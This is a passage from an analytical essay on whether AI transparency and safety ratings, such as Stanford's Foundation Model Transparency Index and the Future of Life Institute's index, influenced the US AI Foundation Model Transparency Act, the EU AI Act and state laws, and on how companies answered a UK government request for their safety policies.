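Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo, Democratic members of the House of Representatives, introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act* on 22 December 2023, about two months after the index came out. The bill would have required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to write rules on what developers must disclose about their models. It never became law.

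The timing and some of the content fit. The bill listed the sources and size of the training data, how people had labelled it, the computing power used, the model's limitations and its results on tests, and the index had indicators on all of these. But the FTC would only have had to consider each item, so the bill didn't make any indicator mandatory.

The bill never names the index. The omission is more significant than it would be in most bills because this one begins with a list of findings, where sponsors set out the evidence for a law. The findings cite three copyright lawsuits, against companies including GitHub and Stability AI, and refer to inaccurate or biased answers about health, loans and housing. The index had just shown that all ten companies it rated were opaque about training data, which would have been good evidence for the sponsors' case.

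The sponsors explained the bill in similar terms. In their announcement, which the local newspaper published as *Beyer, Eshoo Introduce Landmark AI Regulation Bill* (2023), they said that the public generally has no information about the data behind these models. In Graham's *Beyer, Eshoo introduce legislation to establish AI foundation model standards*, Beyer said that the bill would help users decide whether to trust a model, and gave rejected housing applications and faulty medical decisions as examples of the harm from bias. The index may have influenced these reasons, but anyone following the copyright cases could have reached them too.

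Items found in the index and few other places would be better evidence. The 2023 index covered energy use and environmental impact, the pay of the people who prepare training data, and a model's effects on society and the economy. The bill covers none of these. It does cover how models perform on ten kinds of sensitive subject, including elections, policing and employment, which reflects the sponsors' worries about consumers more than the index's focus on how companies build their models.

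The bill's definition of a foundation model clearly comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Both texts cover a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" on tasks threatening security or public health, even if its developer has installed safeguards. Stanford researchers also contributed by coining the term "foundation model" and describing such models as trained on "broad data", but they did so in 2021, two years before the index existed.

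In March 2026, Beyer introduced a new version of his bill, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*. According to FedScoop, his co-sponsors were Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat. The new bill is stricter than the first because the FTC would have to require the listed information rather than just consider it. It also covers fewer companies. A developer could be covered by having more than 10 million monthly users, up from 30,000, or by training a model with a very large amount of computing power.

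Two more editions of the index had come out by then, but the new bill doesn't mention it either, and has no findings section where a mention might have appeared. Some of the changes move the bill away from the index. The bill drops the item on how people label data and exempts fully open-source models, whereas the index scores open and closed developers on the same indicators.

The bill's wording again resembles that of other laws. Its computing power threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, closely follows California's SB 53. The bill also asks for a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the sources of training data, and the EU AI Act uses the same phrase for its own summary of training content. Beyer may not have wanted to draw attention to the overlap with the EU law, since he told Bloomberg Government in *AI Transparency Requirements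 Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, "We're trying not to be Europe with the heavy-touch EU AI Act".

Bloomberg Government gives another reason for the new bill. AI companies had asked for a single federal rule in place of different ones in California, New York and Colorado, and the White House had just proposed a national framework that would override state laws. This demand gave Beyer reason to revive his bill whether or not Stanford was still scoring companies.

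The index may still have influenced the bill. Congressional staff often consult academics, and a researcher who had worked on the index could have suggested items for the list without the text showing it. An early draft with comments, or a statement from one of the sponsors, could show this. Without either, the evidence shows only that the bill and the index called for some of the same information at about the same time, which is a weaker claim than the one Wan and colleagues make.

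### The claim about the EU AI Act

The index could have contributed only some of Europe's disclosure requirements, because others came before it. The European Parliament voted for its version of the AI Act in June 2023, four months before the first index was published. That version already required developers of foundation models to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on, and to describe the computing power and time that training took.

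Negotiators from the Parliament, the member states and the European Commission agreed on the final terms in December 2023, so the index came out in time to affect the last weeks of bargaining. Evidence that it did would be a disclosure requirement that appears only in drafts from after October and resembles one of the index's indicators more closely than anything the negotiators had already discussed. A negotiator's account would also help.

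The Act's influence on the index is easier to establish than the reverse. In June 2023, before publishing their first index, researchers at the Stanford centre graded ten developers on how well they complied with the Parliament's draft, which meant turning the proposed rules into scoring criteria. If the final Act resembles the index, part of the reason may be that the index's designers had studied the draft.

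Wan and colleagues also expect their indicators and the companies' reports to support later work on standards and disclosure rules. This more modest role is easier to believe. Even if the ratings did not prompt a rule on energy use, they could help an official write a better one by showing that a company has already reported the figure, in what units, and what reasons its competitors gave for refusing.

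### When a government asked

In October 2023, shortly before the AI summit at Bletchley Park, the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Six did so on 27 October, the day the government published its own list of 42 good practices in nine categories. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues describe these events in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, published by a research centre at Cambridge.

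Fifteen researchers then compared the companies' policies with the government's list. For each practice, a policy earned two points if it met the standard, one if it might have met it, and none if it did not. At least two people checked each score. The table's last column shows how the same companies responded to FLI's first survey a year later.

| Company | Share of points | Researchers' grade | FLI's first survey, 2024 |
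|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Links only |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Links only |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Not rated |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Refused |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Not rated |
| Meta | 48% | F | Links only |

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues write that no company met more than 82% of the practices, but the percentages are shares of points, not of practices. A company whose policy might have met all 42 practices, but did not clearly meet any of them, would have scored 50%.

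The scores also depended on how companies read the request. Anthropic lost points on data because it seems to have thought the government was asking only about its users' data, not all its training data. Amazon's reply was short. Microsoft's section on how it would handle increasingly capable models only referred to a policy that OpenAI was still writing. All six companies met the practice of conducting safety research, which the reviewers took as a sign that the government had worded it too loosely.

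Four of these companies received both requests. All four published policies for the government, but none answered FLI's questions in 2024. A government can offer a place at a summit and can legislate if it dislikes the answers, while FLI could offer only a grade. FLI had also wanted a pause on these companies' work in 2023, which may have made them less eager to help.

The requests were also very different. The government let companies describe their policies in their own words, and Anthropic spread its answer over several web pages, whereas FLI sent 85 questions. The government may also have asked other companies that refused, in which case its success rate was lower than six out of six.

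In early 2024, a few months after Bletchley, all four companies prepared reports on 100 indicators for the FMTI's university team, which was probably more work than either of the other requests. So a rater without any legal power could get the same companies to respond, though Anthropic sent no report for the next edition. The British government made its request only once, so that request doesn't show whether companies would have kept replying to a government.

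The companies disclosed more in response to the government, but there is less evidence that they changed their practices. Only Anthropic had a published policy on how its precautions would increase with its models' abilities. Google DeepMind and OpenAI replied that they were preparing theirs. The researchers urged the other companies to publish such policies as a priority, and OpenAI did so that December. But OpenAI had already announced the policy and a team to lead the work, so it might have published the policy even without the request or the score.

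Governments can also order companies to act. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the US Commerce Department cited national security when it ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its release. Anthropic had the best grade in FLI's index at the time. The order concerned what the model could do, which a grade for the company's safety practices doesn't measure.

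### How laws enter the ratings

The government supplied all 42 criteria that the researchers used to score the British replies. One of the researchers, Zach Stein-Perlman, started AI Lab Watch the following year. FLI's index now also draws on government rules, and FLI describes how in its published method.

Three of the 37 indicators record how a company has responded to government schemes. They cover the pledges from the Seoul summit, signing of the EU's Code of Practice, and reports to the G7's Hiroshima process, a voluntary system for disclosing how companies manage AI risks. All three are among the ten indicators for information sharing. With equal weighting, they would together account for about 0.2 points of the overall score, nearly as much as the gap between Z.ai and xAI in July 2026.

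The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has also expanded the list of legal provisions it gives its experts. In December 2025, its grading sheets included comparisons between indicators and the EU's Code of Practice. For July 2026, it added SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, including provisions that had not yet taken effect. FLI told the experts to treat the provisions as context, not as a scoring guide, and to rely on their own judgement. Outsiders can't tell how much weight the experts gave the provisions.

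The sheets also explain China's laws and technical standards, so that experts don't judge Chinese companies by the Western practice of publishing voluntary policies. FLI concluded that the ratings of Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud "largely" reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership. It advised all three to stop deferring passively to regulators and do more of their own safety research.

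This makes it risky for a legislator to cite a rating as independent evidence. Suppose an Illinois legislator cites low grades as proof that companies neglect outside audits. If FLI's experts marked the companies down partly because the grading sheet listed the audits that SB 315 requires, the legislator's evidence is partly based on the state's own standard.

Existential safety would be a better test of whether the index influences laws. FLI says that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address this domain, so legislators could not simply have copied a rule on it from one another. If a future law required developers to publish a plan for controlling superhuman AI, the index would be a more plausible source than it is for another rule on audits or model cards. But FLI also campaigns for regulation, and a legislator might have heard the idea from its lobbyists without reading the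 index.
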